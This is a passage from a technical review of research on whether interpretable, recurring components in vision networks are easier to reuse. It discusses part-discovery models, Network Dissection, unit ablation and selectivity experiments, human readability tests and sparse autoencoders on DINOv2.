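The reconstruction term $L_{\text{rec}}$ is low when the parts add up to the original image. The overlap term rises when several copies cover the same pixels. The resources term sets a quota so that no single copy draws everything. The norm term keeps the values behind the masks small, which speeds up training.

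These terms left a loophole. If each of four copies draws the whole image at a quarter of its strength, the copies add up to a perfect reconstruction without exceeding the image anywhere. Cheng and Chin saw networks learn to do this, and closed the loophole by counting every pixel above a threshold as fully occupied.

To make the same parts recur across images, the system also learns a dictionary of entries called prototypes. A small additional network turns each part into a vector, and K-means, a standard clustering method, groups the vectors from the current and recent images. Each prototype is matched to a cluster centre, and training pulls the prototypes and the parts closer together. A second dictionary does the same for pairs of parts, such as two lines that meet in a T. The copies also receive information about the prototypes closest to their current parts, so the dictionary influences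 the next round of proposals.

In an optional last stage, Cheng and Chin reward the network for parts that are in one piece, with smooth outlines and no holes. This stage needs no labels, but it builds in a human idea of what a natural part looks like.

### Measuring whether parts recur

Cheng and Chin measured recurrence with a score called clustering information gain (CIG). They cluster the parts from all test images and calculate the mean clustering error (MCE), the average distance from a part to the nearest cluster centre. For $N$ images with $N_P$ parts each, where $r_j^{(i)}$ is the vector for part $j$ of image $i$ and $C$ is the set of centres,

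$$\mathrm{MCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N_P}\sum_{j=1}^{N_P}\min_{c \in C}\lVert r_j^{(i)} - c\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{CIG} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MCE}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{MCE}_{\text{rand}}}.$$

$\mathrm{MCE}_{\text{rand}}$ is the error for random pieces of the same images. Suppose two images have two parts each, and each part's vector contains only its length. If the model's parts have lengths 1.0, 1.2, 5.0 and 5.2, two clusters centred on 1.1 and 5.1 give an error of 0.1. If the random pieces have lengths 1, 2, 4 and 5, the best centres are 1.5 and 4.5, and the error is 0.5. The CIG is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8, or 80%. Parts that nobody could name would get the same score if they recurred as often.

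The experiments used three data sets in which colours and edges do not reveal where one part ends and another begins. LineWorld has 50,000 generated images of shapes made of straight lines. OmniGlot has handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and ShapeNet5 has about 21,000 3D models of beds, chairs, tables, sofas and lamps. The competing methods, DFF, SCOPS and UPD, use a pretrained network's features to look for recurring parts. The table gives the CIG in per cent, with scores for the true lines and strokes where available.

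| Parts | LineWorld | OmniGlot | ShapeNet5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFF | 33.1 | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| SCOPS | 35.7 | 38.6 | 23.1 |
| UPD | 36.3 | 42.8 | 25.4 |
| TDL without the shape reward | 57.0 | 65.1 | 52.9 |
| TDL | 58.0 | 68.5 | 54.6 |
| True parts | 64.6 | 75.8 | Not given |

The parts TDL found were fairly close to the true ones, and the shape reward contributed little to the CIG. The data sets favour TDL, though, because the competing methods depend on colours and textures, which these images lack.

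Cheng and Chin also trained a version without the clustering step. On LineWorld, its reconstructions had a 91.3% overlap with the original images, compared with 92.3% for the version with clustering. But it cut the images into nearly random shapes, and its CIG was 26.3% instead of 54.6%. These two networks would suit a test of reuse well, because both have parts and preserve about the same amount of the image, but only one has parts that recur. The published comparison covers reconstruction, CIG and shape, but not performance on a new task.

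### Transfer and human ratings

To test reuse, Cheng and Chin trained TDL on 11,470 models of chairs, benches, cabinets, bookshelves and bathtubs. They then trained it further on a few hundred examples of a new category and measured how well the parts added up to the original shape. The table shows the overlap between the combined parts and the original shape, as a percentage of the total space they fill together.

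| New category | Examples | With earlier training | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 233 | 67.3 | 18.1 |
| Lamp | 532 | 61.1 | 18.3 |
| Sofa | 550 | 62.2 | 21.5 |
| Table | 580 | 68.3 | 19.9 |

The earlier training clearly helped, but the experiment does not show that the dictionary was the reason. A few hundred examples are too few to train most networks from scratch, so an ordinary network might have gained as much from earlier training. The researchers trained a dense autoencoder, which compresses each image into a single vector, but they used it only as a reference for reconstruction on the original data sets, not on the new categories. It did slightly better than TDL on the original data, with an overlap of 97.7% against 94.3% on LineWorld. The new task was also the same as the old one, cutting up and rebuilding shapes, and the network's weights changed during the new training, so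 this is not reuse in the strict sense of taking a component as it is.

A second test used labels for the lines in LineWorld-style images and for four possible relations between them, such as parallel. After further training, TDL identified 74.8% of the relations correctly. The competing methods reached 26 to 29%, about as good as guessing, because they had not found the lines. This suggests that finding the right parts helps with a task about those parts.

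Three human annotators rated how each method divided 500 OmniGlot characters into strokes. They judged whether a person could redraw the character from the proposed strokes and how natural that would feel. They rejected about 65% of the competing methods' results as not being strokes, and rated TDL much higher. Across ten models, those with higher CIG received better ratings.

For handwriting, then, models with more recurring parts also tended to have more understandable parts. However, training was stopped early for six of the ten models, and an undertrained model is likely to do badly on both measures. In addition, the annotators judged whether strokes looked natural, which is easier than saying what a prototype stands for and predicting when it will be active.

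### Inspecting and revising unlabelled concepts

A group led from TU Darmstadt combined slots with codebooks in *Neural Concept Binder* (2024). Their system, NCB, first learns to reconstruct images of geometric solids. It gives each object a slot and divides the slot into 8 or 16 blocks, which tend to hold different properties, such as colour or shape. A clustering method then groups each block's vectors from many images, without a preset number of clusters. For a new object, NCB finds the closest stored vector in each block and outputs that vector's cluster number. This reduces the object's description from 2,048 continuous numbers to at most 16 integers. For example, "H5" means cluster 5 in block H.

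The Darmstadt researchers trained decision trees to predict object properties from these integers. For comparison, they used the continuous vectors of SysBinder, the slot-and-block network that NCB builds on. The table shows accuracy in per cent on CLEVR and CLEVR-Easy, where objects vary only in shape, colour and position.

| Labelled objects | Continuous, CLEVR-Easy | NCB, CLEVR-Easy | Continuous, CLEVR | NCB, CLEVR |
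|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64.9 | 94.2 | 79.1 | 88.6 |
| 50 | 91.1 | 95.9 | 93.3 | 94.7 |
| 200 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 97.6 | 96.8 |
| 2,000 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 97.3 |

The integers did much better with 20 labels and slightly worse with 200 or more, when the lost detail began to matter. This resembles the simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues, in which a better-arranged code helped only when labels were scarce. The results varied a lot between training runs, so the difference on CLEVR is less certain than the one on CLEVR-Easy.

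Nobody looked at the clusters before the trees used them, so interpretation cannot explain the advantage. Discreteness alone cannot explain it either. On CLEVR with 20 labels, turning SysBinder's vectors into symbols with its own internal codebooks gave only 49.8% accuracy, and replacing NCB's usual clustering method with K-means gave 73.5%, both below the continuous vectors. The advantage came from having a small number of clusters that matched the objects' properties. The comparison lacks an ordinary dense embedding, because the continuous vectors were already divided into slots and blocks.

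A harder task was a Sudoku in which pictures of objects replace the digits. All the pictures for one digit share certain properties, such as being yellow spheres. A decision tree learns to translate pictures into digits from up to ten examples per digit, and a standard program then solves the puzzle. Each puzzle has 51 pictures, and a single mistake can make it unsolvable. If mistakes were independent, solving half the puzzles would require about 98.7% accuracy per picture. With ten examples per digit, the program solved about half the puzzles using NCB's codes, compared with 61% using a network trained on labelled properties. It solved none using SysBinder's discrete codes. The researchers did not try SysBinder's continuous vectors on this task.

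People can inspect an NCB cluster by looking at example objects, comparing it with another cluster, or swapping it into an object and regenerating the image. They can then merge two clusters that both represent purple, or delete a useless one. In the Sudoku experiment, the "human" edits came from a program that knew the objects' true properties and deleted clusters that were unimportant for predicting them. These edits improved the results, especially when there were few examples, but the experiment did not test whether a person would understand the clusters.

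To edit the clusters, the researchers had the language model GPT-4 describe the objects in example images, then deleted any cluster whose objects had no described property in common. This helped when there were few examples per digit but hurt when there were more. The researchers think GPT-4's inconsistent descriptions led them to delete clusters that carried useful information. If so, the tree had been reusing components that GPT-4 could not describe correctly.

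Another classifier learned rules such as "large grey cube" from NCB's clusters. An analysis of its decisions identified five clusters for this class, and a person who inspected them read the rule as "a large gray object". This omits the shape, but size and colour were enough because the other two classes were small metal cubes and large blue spheres. One of the five clusters was useful to the classifier even though it contained both red and grey objects and so can't be described by a single colour word.

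Interpretation clearly helped when the training data were misleading. In one experiment, the colour grey indicated the class in the training images but not in the test images. Setting the clusters for grey to zero and retraining the classifier greatly reduced its dependence on colour. This repair required knowing which clusters stood for grey, whereas the decision trees had reused the clusters without any interpretation. The repair was tested on only one model.

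### Recognising unseen Chinese characters

Most Chinese characters consist of smaller parts, called radicals, that recur in other characters. Many recognition systems use this by learning to spell out a character's radicals or strokes from a human-made list. *CoLa* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a network find the parts itself.

CoLa uses slot attention to divide a character into three components, each a vector of 128 numbers. Together, the components must reproduce features from a frozen DINOv2 network with two extra layers on top. CoLa also learns to match each training image to printed versions of the same character, so it uses character labels but not part labels. To recognise a character that was not in the training data, it divides ten printed versions of each candidate into components and chooses the candidate whose average components are closest to those of the image.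 The slots must start from the same values each time, or the same part could end up in different slots.

The strongest competitor in most of the tests was CCR-CLIP, which matches images with written sequences of radicals. The table shows accuracy on handwritten characters that neither system had seen in training. In the last row, every test character contains at least one radical that does not appear in any training character.

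| Test | CCR-CLIP | CoLa |
|---|---|---|
| New characters, after training on 500 | 21.8% | 68.6% |
| New characters, after training on 2,755 | 73.0% | 82.7% |
| New characters with new radicals | 11.2% | 70.4% |

CoLa's largest lead was on new radicals. A system that matches images to named radicals has no examples of a new radical to learn from, but CoLa can still compare it with the printed versions. Unlabelled components were therefore more reusable here than human-defined ones.

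Shi and colleagues present pictures as evidence that CoLa's components are interpretable, and some of the components shown match radicals. CoLa divides complex characters into larger pieces than people do. The researchers did not check whether recognition was better when the pieces matched the human divisions. After training on historical documents, CoLa also divided up characters from oracle bone script, an ancient script, and retrieved similar-looking ones, but the evidence for this is a set of examples rather than a measured accuracy.

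The experiment also lacks a dense baseline, which would use DINOv2's features and printed versions of the test characters, as CoLa does, but match one undivided vector per character. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the three parts. Each part is also a distributed vector with no corresponding dictionary entry. CoLa reuses a way of dividing characters and comparing the pieces rather than a fixed set of symbols.

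### Parts and symbols against strong dense embeddings

*Extracting Symbolic Sequences from Visual Representations via Self-Supervised Learning* (Martinez Pozos and Meza Ruiz, 2025) compares symbols with a strong dense embedding. It trains one network to describe the output of a frozen DINO network, a predecessor of DINOv2, with a sequence of up to eight symbols. Another network reads the sequence and is trained to match DINO's representation of the image. It must also do this from short sequences, which encourages the first symbols to capture the most general information.

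On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, a linear readout of DINO's own embedding reached 92.6% accuracy, while the best symbol code in the main comparison reached 53.0%. The best version with a nearest-entry codebook reached 33.7%. In one set of runs, accuracy rose from 27.5% with one-symbol sequences to 43.9% with eight-symbol sequences.

The gap arose because the second network had not learned to put the relevant information into the symbols. The symbols had enough capacity, since eight of them from a vocabulary of 256 can carry 64 bits, and identifying one of ten categories takes only about 3.3 bits. Training was short and used only CIFAR-10, so better methods may narrow the gap.

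The study also offers weak evidence that the most readable symbols may not be the most useful. Martinez Pozos and Meza Ruiz found the clearest symbols with a training method whose best readout accuracy was 33.4%. The method that reached 53.0% added noise during training, which made the symbols harder to interpret. The evidence is weak because they judged clarity by looking at examples. Symbol 279 consistently marked the bodies of birds, but symbols for ships were less consistent and often marked the background.

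In illustrations from *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication* (2026), single bits of a learned binary code seem to track properties shared by different categories. The images for one bit come from the categories warplane, black stork and kite. Such examples are a reason to look for reusable components, but they do not show how often a bit departs from its apparent meaning. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) applied an eight-entry codebook to a frozen video model and found that symbol frequencies differed between types of action. But the symbols carried at most 0.12 bits of information about the action, the data came from only 48 videos, and the study did not include a test on a new task.

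The evidence for slots is stronger. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024) trained more than 600 question-answering models on 15 types of image representation. They concluded that combining the strengths of slots and large pretrained models is a promising approach.

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) compares two slot models, DINOSAURv2 and SigLIPSAUR2, with the dense encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP2 on answering questions about generated scenes with unfamiliar combinations of properties. The slot models did better on the harder tests. They were also generally preferable when training images were few or lacked variety, or when little computing power was available for the network that answers the questions. On easier tests, the dense encoders could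 match and sometimes beat them, but typically needed large, varied training sets and a bigger answering network.

The dense embeddings were therefore reusable, though often less efficiently. The answering networks used the slots without anyone having to name or inspect them. The vectors inside the slots can also be fully distributed, so the slots' advantage is evidence that representing objects separately helps, whether or not a person can interpret the representations.

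## What single units in trained networks show

The systems in the previous section had recurring parts because their designers built them in. Ordinary vision networks have no such parts built in, yet some of their units respond to things people can name, such as table lamps or bicycle wheels. Researchers can therefore count these units, change their number, and see whether the network becomes less useful.

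### Matching units to concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the search for interpretable units in convolutional networks. Each unit in such a network applies the same small filter at every position in the image, producing an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers that shows where the unit responds. The paper compared these maps with image labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers.

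For each unit $k$, the method finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. It enlarges the activation map to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. It then compares this region with the labelled region for a concept, $L_c(x)$, by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

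Suppose, over all the images, a unit's regions cover 10,000 pixels, lamps cover 12,000, and 2,000 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 20,000 pixels, so the score is 0.10. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, it gets the label with the highest score. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect, or "unique detectors".

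The cutoff of 0.04 is lenient. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share only about 8% of their area, so a "lamp detector" could pass with more than 90% of its strongest responses outside lamps. The expected score for an unrelated unit and concept is still much lower, about 0.0025 if each covers 0.5% of the pixels. Passing the test therefore shows a real link between a unit and a concept, but not that the unit responds only to that concept.

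The label also describes only a unit's strongest responses. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, describes one unit that detects paintings and another that detects horses. With a looser threshold, both units best matched the colour brown. A readout receives a unit's full range of values, so one that uses the horse unit may be relying on the colour brown as well as on horses.

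People mostly agreed with the method's labels in the upper layers. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early and fairly small network, raters judged 194 of 256 units interpretable. They accepted the method's labels for 71% of these units, compared with 91% for labels written by people. The method misses concepts outside its collection, such as the corner of a room, and concepts that a group of units represents jointly.

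This AlexNet had learned to classify photographs from Places, a collection of scenes with labels such as "bedroom". The training labels did not mark the beds and lamps in the photographs, so its object detectors are unlabelled components. The detectors that appeared depended on the training task. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour. Hinton's family-tree network similarly had no unit for sex because its task did not require one. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

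### Rotating a layer

Units may be readable because most directions in a layer match some concept, in which case the units are no more special than any other set of axes, or because training aligns individual units with concepts. Earlier work had favoured the first explanation because it found no difference between single units and random combinations of them.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. They drew a random 256-by-256 rotation matrix $Q$, replaced the layer's output $f(x)$ with $Qf(x)$, and repeated the dissection. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and smaller rotations removed fewer. Zhou and colleagues later applied ten random rotations each to a network trained on Places and one trained on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and it fell further in the Places network, which had more to begin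 with. The units in these networks therefore line up with concepts better than random directions do.

The rotation removed no information, because upper layers that first undo it give exactly the same answers as before. Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability is not necessary for telling classes apart.

This argument assumes that whoever builds the upper layers knows the rotation $Q$. For a new task, the readout has to be learned from examples, so Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training still works on rotated features. They took an AlexNet that recognised 365 kinds of scene with 50.3% accuracy, froze its convolutional layers, and retrained the three layers above from scratch on the same scenes. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original features and to 51.7% with randomly rotated ones.

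The result counts against the strong claim that a component must be interpretable to be reusable. Most of the readable units had disappeared, yet the new layers could use the remaining code almost as well. The concepts remained as directions, but these directions do not count as components because the new layers needed the task's labels to find them.

However, the test was easy for the rotated code. The new layers were dense, so they could undo the rotation, and they had about 1.6 million labelled photographs to learn from. The task was also the one the frozen features had originally been trained for. The theory predicts that rotation makes features harder to reuse when a readout can use only a few units and has few labels, and neither restriction applied here. The experiment is therefore little evidence for or against the weak claim that interpretable components are easier to reuse. The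 loss of 80% of the detectors makes a version of that claim more plausible for real networks, because it shows that their axes contain some useful structure that mixing could destroy.

### Detectors and accuracy on new tasks

There is some evidence that networks with more readable units work better for new tasks. Bau and colleagues froze the last convolutional layer of several networks and trained a linear support vector machine on each to recognise 40 human actions. Networks with more object detectors tended to reach higher accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency on three other data sets, two of scenes and one of objects.

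Several things other than readability could explain the correlation. In both studies the networks fell into two clusters, with the supervised networks ahead of the self-supervised ones on both measures, so training with labels may have improved both. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, pointed out that larger networks have more units to count and that deeper layers are more selective, so size and depth could also produce the correlation. The correlation also had an exception, because the best network for recognising actions was a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, although the same architecture trained on Places had more object detectors. Bau and colleagues suggested that the detected concepts also have to suit the new task.

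The readout gives another reason for doubt. Like ridge regression, a linear support vector machine with the usual L2 penalty is unaffected by a rotation of its input features. Rotating these networks' features would therefore remove most of the detectors but leave accuracy on the new tasks unchanged. This readout does not need concepts to sit on single units, so such a need cannot explain why some networks transferred better.

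Other experiments changed the number of detectors without much effect on accuracy. Tripling the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and removing the dense layers above it, produced many more unique detectors but lowered accuracy on Places by about half a percentage point. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspected that the rescaling makes it easy for a network to rotate its axes during training.

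### Units that keep or change their meaning

In the experiments above, the units stayed frozen when they were used for a new task. Engineers often fine-tune instead, which means they continue training the whole network on the new task. Fine-tuning shows which units stay the same even when training can change them, though it is not reuse in the strict sense.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places and a Places-trained AlexNet on ImageNet. They compared the concept labels of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer before and after fine-tuning.

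| Direction of fine-tuning | Units that kept their concept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to Places | 139 of 256 | 54% |
| Places to ImageNet | 135 of 256 | 53% |

About half the units therefore kept their meaning, though nothing required it. Most of the rest switched to something that looked similar. Of the 117 units that changed between ImageNet and Places, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours, and 13 to a similar type of object. Only 8 showed no clear resemblance. A detector for white dogs became a detector for waterfalls, and two other dog detectors began responding to horses and cows, which appear in Places scenes such as pastures.

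The fine-tuned networks reached almost the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch, and got there faster. Some of that speed may have come from the units that kept their concepts, but the units that changed were probably useful starting points too. A unit that responds to white, textured areas can help find waterfalls even if its previous label was "dog". The experiment did not separate the two contributions. It also tracked only each unit's best-matching concept, which could change several times before settling.

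### Removing selective units

A readable unit may also be unimportant to the network that contains it. Morcos and colleagues tested this for units that favour one class of image. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

$$\mathrm{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

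They then ablated units one at a time, fixing each unit's activation at zero, and measured how much worse the network performed. Selective units were no more important than others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective units did less harm on average, although this was mostly due to the early layers. In a larger ImageNet network, removing selective units also did no extra damage. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that explaining networks through them could be misleading.

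Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the average over all classes hides large losses on particular classes. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered an AlexNet's overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half the units in the last convolutional layer, when removed, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

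With 365 classes, some class will show a sizeable drop by chance, so these figures need a baseline. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random and removed single directions from the rotated version. The largest losses on individual classes were smaller than when they removed single units from the original layer. They also removed the units that mattered most for a given class, one after another. Removing five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

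The two findings are compatible. A bed unit contributes little to most decisions and a lot to a few, as one would expect of a component that a sparse readout could use. However, all these experiments removed units from networks whose upper layers had learned to rely on them, so they do not show that a network needs such units.

### Training networks without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the training loss:

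$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the units in each layer, averaged over layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They left out the final layer, which has to be selective because its units stand for the classes.

On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Lowering selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.60%. At 0.12, accuracy was back to about its original level, and below 0.10 it declined. On CIFAR-10, removing about 60% of a smaller network's selectivity had no effect on accuracy, and removing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity even slightly lowered accuracy, and in the most extreme case the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy fell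 to about 25%.

A network could have satisfied the penalty by rotating its selective directions away from the units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching each layer for the most selective weighted sums of units. The sums they found also became less selective as the penalty increased, though only slightly in the last two convolutional layers. So the penalty had mostly reduced selectivity rather than moving it into combinations of units. This goes further than the rotation experiment, which left every concept available as a direction.

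Class selectivity is a poor measure of interpretability, however. If the toy world's four images are four classes, and units have the value 1 when active and 0 when inactive, a combination-code unit that responds only to red circles has a selectivity of 1. A colour unit responds to red circles and red squares. Its average activation is 1 for its most activating class and 1/3 across the other three, so its selectivity is 0.5. The colour unit is just as easy to interpret and would be useful for more tasks, but a penalty on selectivity would favour it over the red-circle unit. The gain on Tiny ImageNet might therefore mean that networks benefit from units shared by several classes, whether or not people can name what those units respond to.

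Morcos and colleagues had acknowledged that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. Neither study tested the networks on a new task. Both used only convolutional networks and small fully connected ones, so they do not show whether the results hold for the vision transformers that later became standard.

### Asking people to read the units

Network Dissection can detect only the concepts on its list. Tests with human participants avoid this limit because they measure whether people can predict what a unit will respond to, even if it isn't a listed concept. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used such a test to find out whether larger models have more readable units. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new images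 activated it more strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The study covered 767 units in nine models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old and has 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Two were vision transformers, and two had been trained on 400 million images with captions. People scored around 80% for every model. No model's units were easier to interpret than GoogLeNet's, and units in the newest designs were slightly harder. Interpretability did not rise with ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from about 60% to 85%.

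Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the most and least activating ones available. When Zimmermann and colleagues used somewhat less extreme images for two of the models, starting with the 99th percentile of activations, scores fell sharply. Participants had learned what kind of image activated a unit most strongly but could predict little of its other behaviour, so many of these units were only partly interpretable.

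Human tests are too expensive to cover whole networks. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that compares images using a model of human similarity judgements. Its scores for single units correlated with the human scores at 0.80. The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, and GoogLeNet again ranked first. Models that were more accurate on ImageNet had less readable units (a correlation of between −0.5 and −0.6), a clearer pattern than the human study had found.

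The same thing happened within a single training run of a ResNet-50. Readability rose steeply during the first pass through the training images, then declined while accuracy on the task it was learning kept improving. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that the network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to understand.

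### Readability in newer vision transformers

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw in the earlier human test. The researchers repeated the test for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, apparently by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer was further above its new baseline, by about 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50. Small differences between models in the 2023 results are therefore unreliable.

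Colin and colleagues designed two new tests without this shortcut. In one, people click on the part of a new image where they expect a feature to respond. In the other, they describe the feature in words, and the test measures how similar their descriptions are. The researchers tested six vision transformers. The features were directions that sparse autoencoders had found in the final representation, rather than single units. In the table, a clicking score of 50 is chance level.

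| Model | Training | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.433 |

The four general-purpose models were all harder to interpret than the similarly sized ViT-B trained on class labels. DINOv2 came last on both measures, although people were more confident in their descriptions of its features than in those of any other model's. Yet its embedding is one of the most reusable, since linear readouts of it come close to the accuracy of retraining the whole network.

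Colin and colleagues also compared readability with performance on three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, labelling the regions of a scene, and identifying which regions belong to the same object. The first two tasks used linear readouts of the frozen models, so they come close to measuring reuse. No correlation was statistically significant, but with only six models a correlation would have to be about 0.8 or stronger to reach significance, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The correlations for classification and scene labelling were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, which gives no support to the idea that readable features make a model more reusable. The readouts were again dense and had plenty of labels.

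The best predictor of a feature's readability was how tightly its responses were concentrated in one part of the image. When a feature responds across a whole scene, people have to guess what it is responding to. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and people could locate them about as well as CLIP's. DINOv3 was also one of the most capable of the six models, so a model can be both useful and fairly readable.

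## Sparse dictionaries extracted from embeddings and the tasks that read them

Because of superposition, a network's reusable components may be directions across many units rather than single units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such directions by learning a dictionary that can rebuild each embedding from a few entries.

Training an SAE needs no labels, so the dictionary exists before anyone chooses a new task, and its entries can count as reusable components.

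### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding

An SAE consists of an encoder and a dictionary. For each dictionary entry, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding $a$. A selection step then keeps the $k$ largest sums and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative ones. The result is the sparse code $s$. To rebuild the embedding, the SAE multiplies each entry $d_j$ by its value in the code and adds the products:

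$$s = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a), \qquad \hat a = \sum_j s_j d_j.$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the entries together to minimise the reconstruction loss $\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2$, averaged over many embeddings. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) also describes an older design without top-$k$ selection. This design sets only negative sums to zero and adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the code's values to the loss, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer entries active.

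Suppose embeddings have two units and the dictionary has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6), which are also the encoder's weights. The table shows how much of each embedding's squared length the SAE recovers when it may keep one or two entries.

| Embedding | Encoder's three sums | Recovered with one entry | Recovered with two entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 2, 0.5, −1.9 | 94% | 100% |
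| (−1.6, −1.2) | −1.6, −1.2, 2 | 100% | 100% |
| (−1, 1) | −1, 1, 0.2 | 50% | 64% |

The embedding (−1.6, −1.2) uses both units, but only the third entry is active in its code, with a strength of 2. In the last row, the embedding (−1, 1) equals exactly 1.75 times the second entry plus 1.25 times the third, but the encoder gives them strengths of only 1 and 0.2 because it scores each entry separately. Training can reduce such errors but does not guarantee the best code for every embedding.

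Allowing more active entries makes the reconstruction more faithful and the code less sparse. Filus and Pokuciński measured this trade-off on several vision models in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026). Their top-$k$ SAEs for CLIP, with twice as many entries as the embedding has units, explained 71% of the variance in the embeddings with 10 active entries, 85% with 32 and 89% with 64. For a small DINOv3 model, the figures were 68%, 71% and 72%. Making the dictionary four times larger added about four percentage points for DINOv3 but changed the CLIP results by about one point.

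### A dictionary for DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to DINOv2 on a large scale in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. The version they studied turns each image into 261 tokens, which are vectors of 768 numbers. Of these, 256 correspond to patches of the image, one is a class token that summarises the image, and four are "registers", extra tokens that the network can use for information about the whole image.

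Fel and colleagues' dictionary has 32,000 entries, about 42 for each unit of the embedding, and on average eight are active per token. The selection step chooses the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so complicated tokens can use more entries than simple ones. They also required every entry to be a weighted average of real embeddings, which makes the dictionary more stable across training runs. To make this practical, they grouped the tokens from 1.4 million ImageNet images into 128,000 clusters and built the entries from the cluster centres. The SAE reconstructed over 88% of the variance.

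They then measured how much existing readouts of DINOv2 depend on each entry. A linear readout with weights $w$ gives an embedding the score $w \cdot a$, leaving out the readout's constant. Replacing the embedding with its reconstruction gives

$$w \cdot a \approx w \cdot \sum_j s_j d_j = \sum_j s_j \,(w \cdot d_j).$$

The readout therefore gives entry $j$ an effective weight of $w \cdot d_j$, and the entry adds $s_j (w \cdot d_j)$ to the score. Averaging this contribution over many tokens gives the entry's importance:

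$$\text{importance}_j = \mathbb{E}[s_j]\,(w \cdot d_j).$$

In the three-entry example, a readout with weights 1 and −1 gives the entries effective weights of 1, −1 and −0.2. If their average strengths are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, their importances are 0.5, −0.1 and −0.16. The third entry is the most active but matters less than the first because its direction is nearly perpendicular to the readout's weights.

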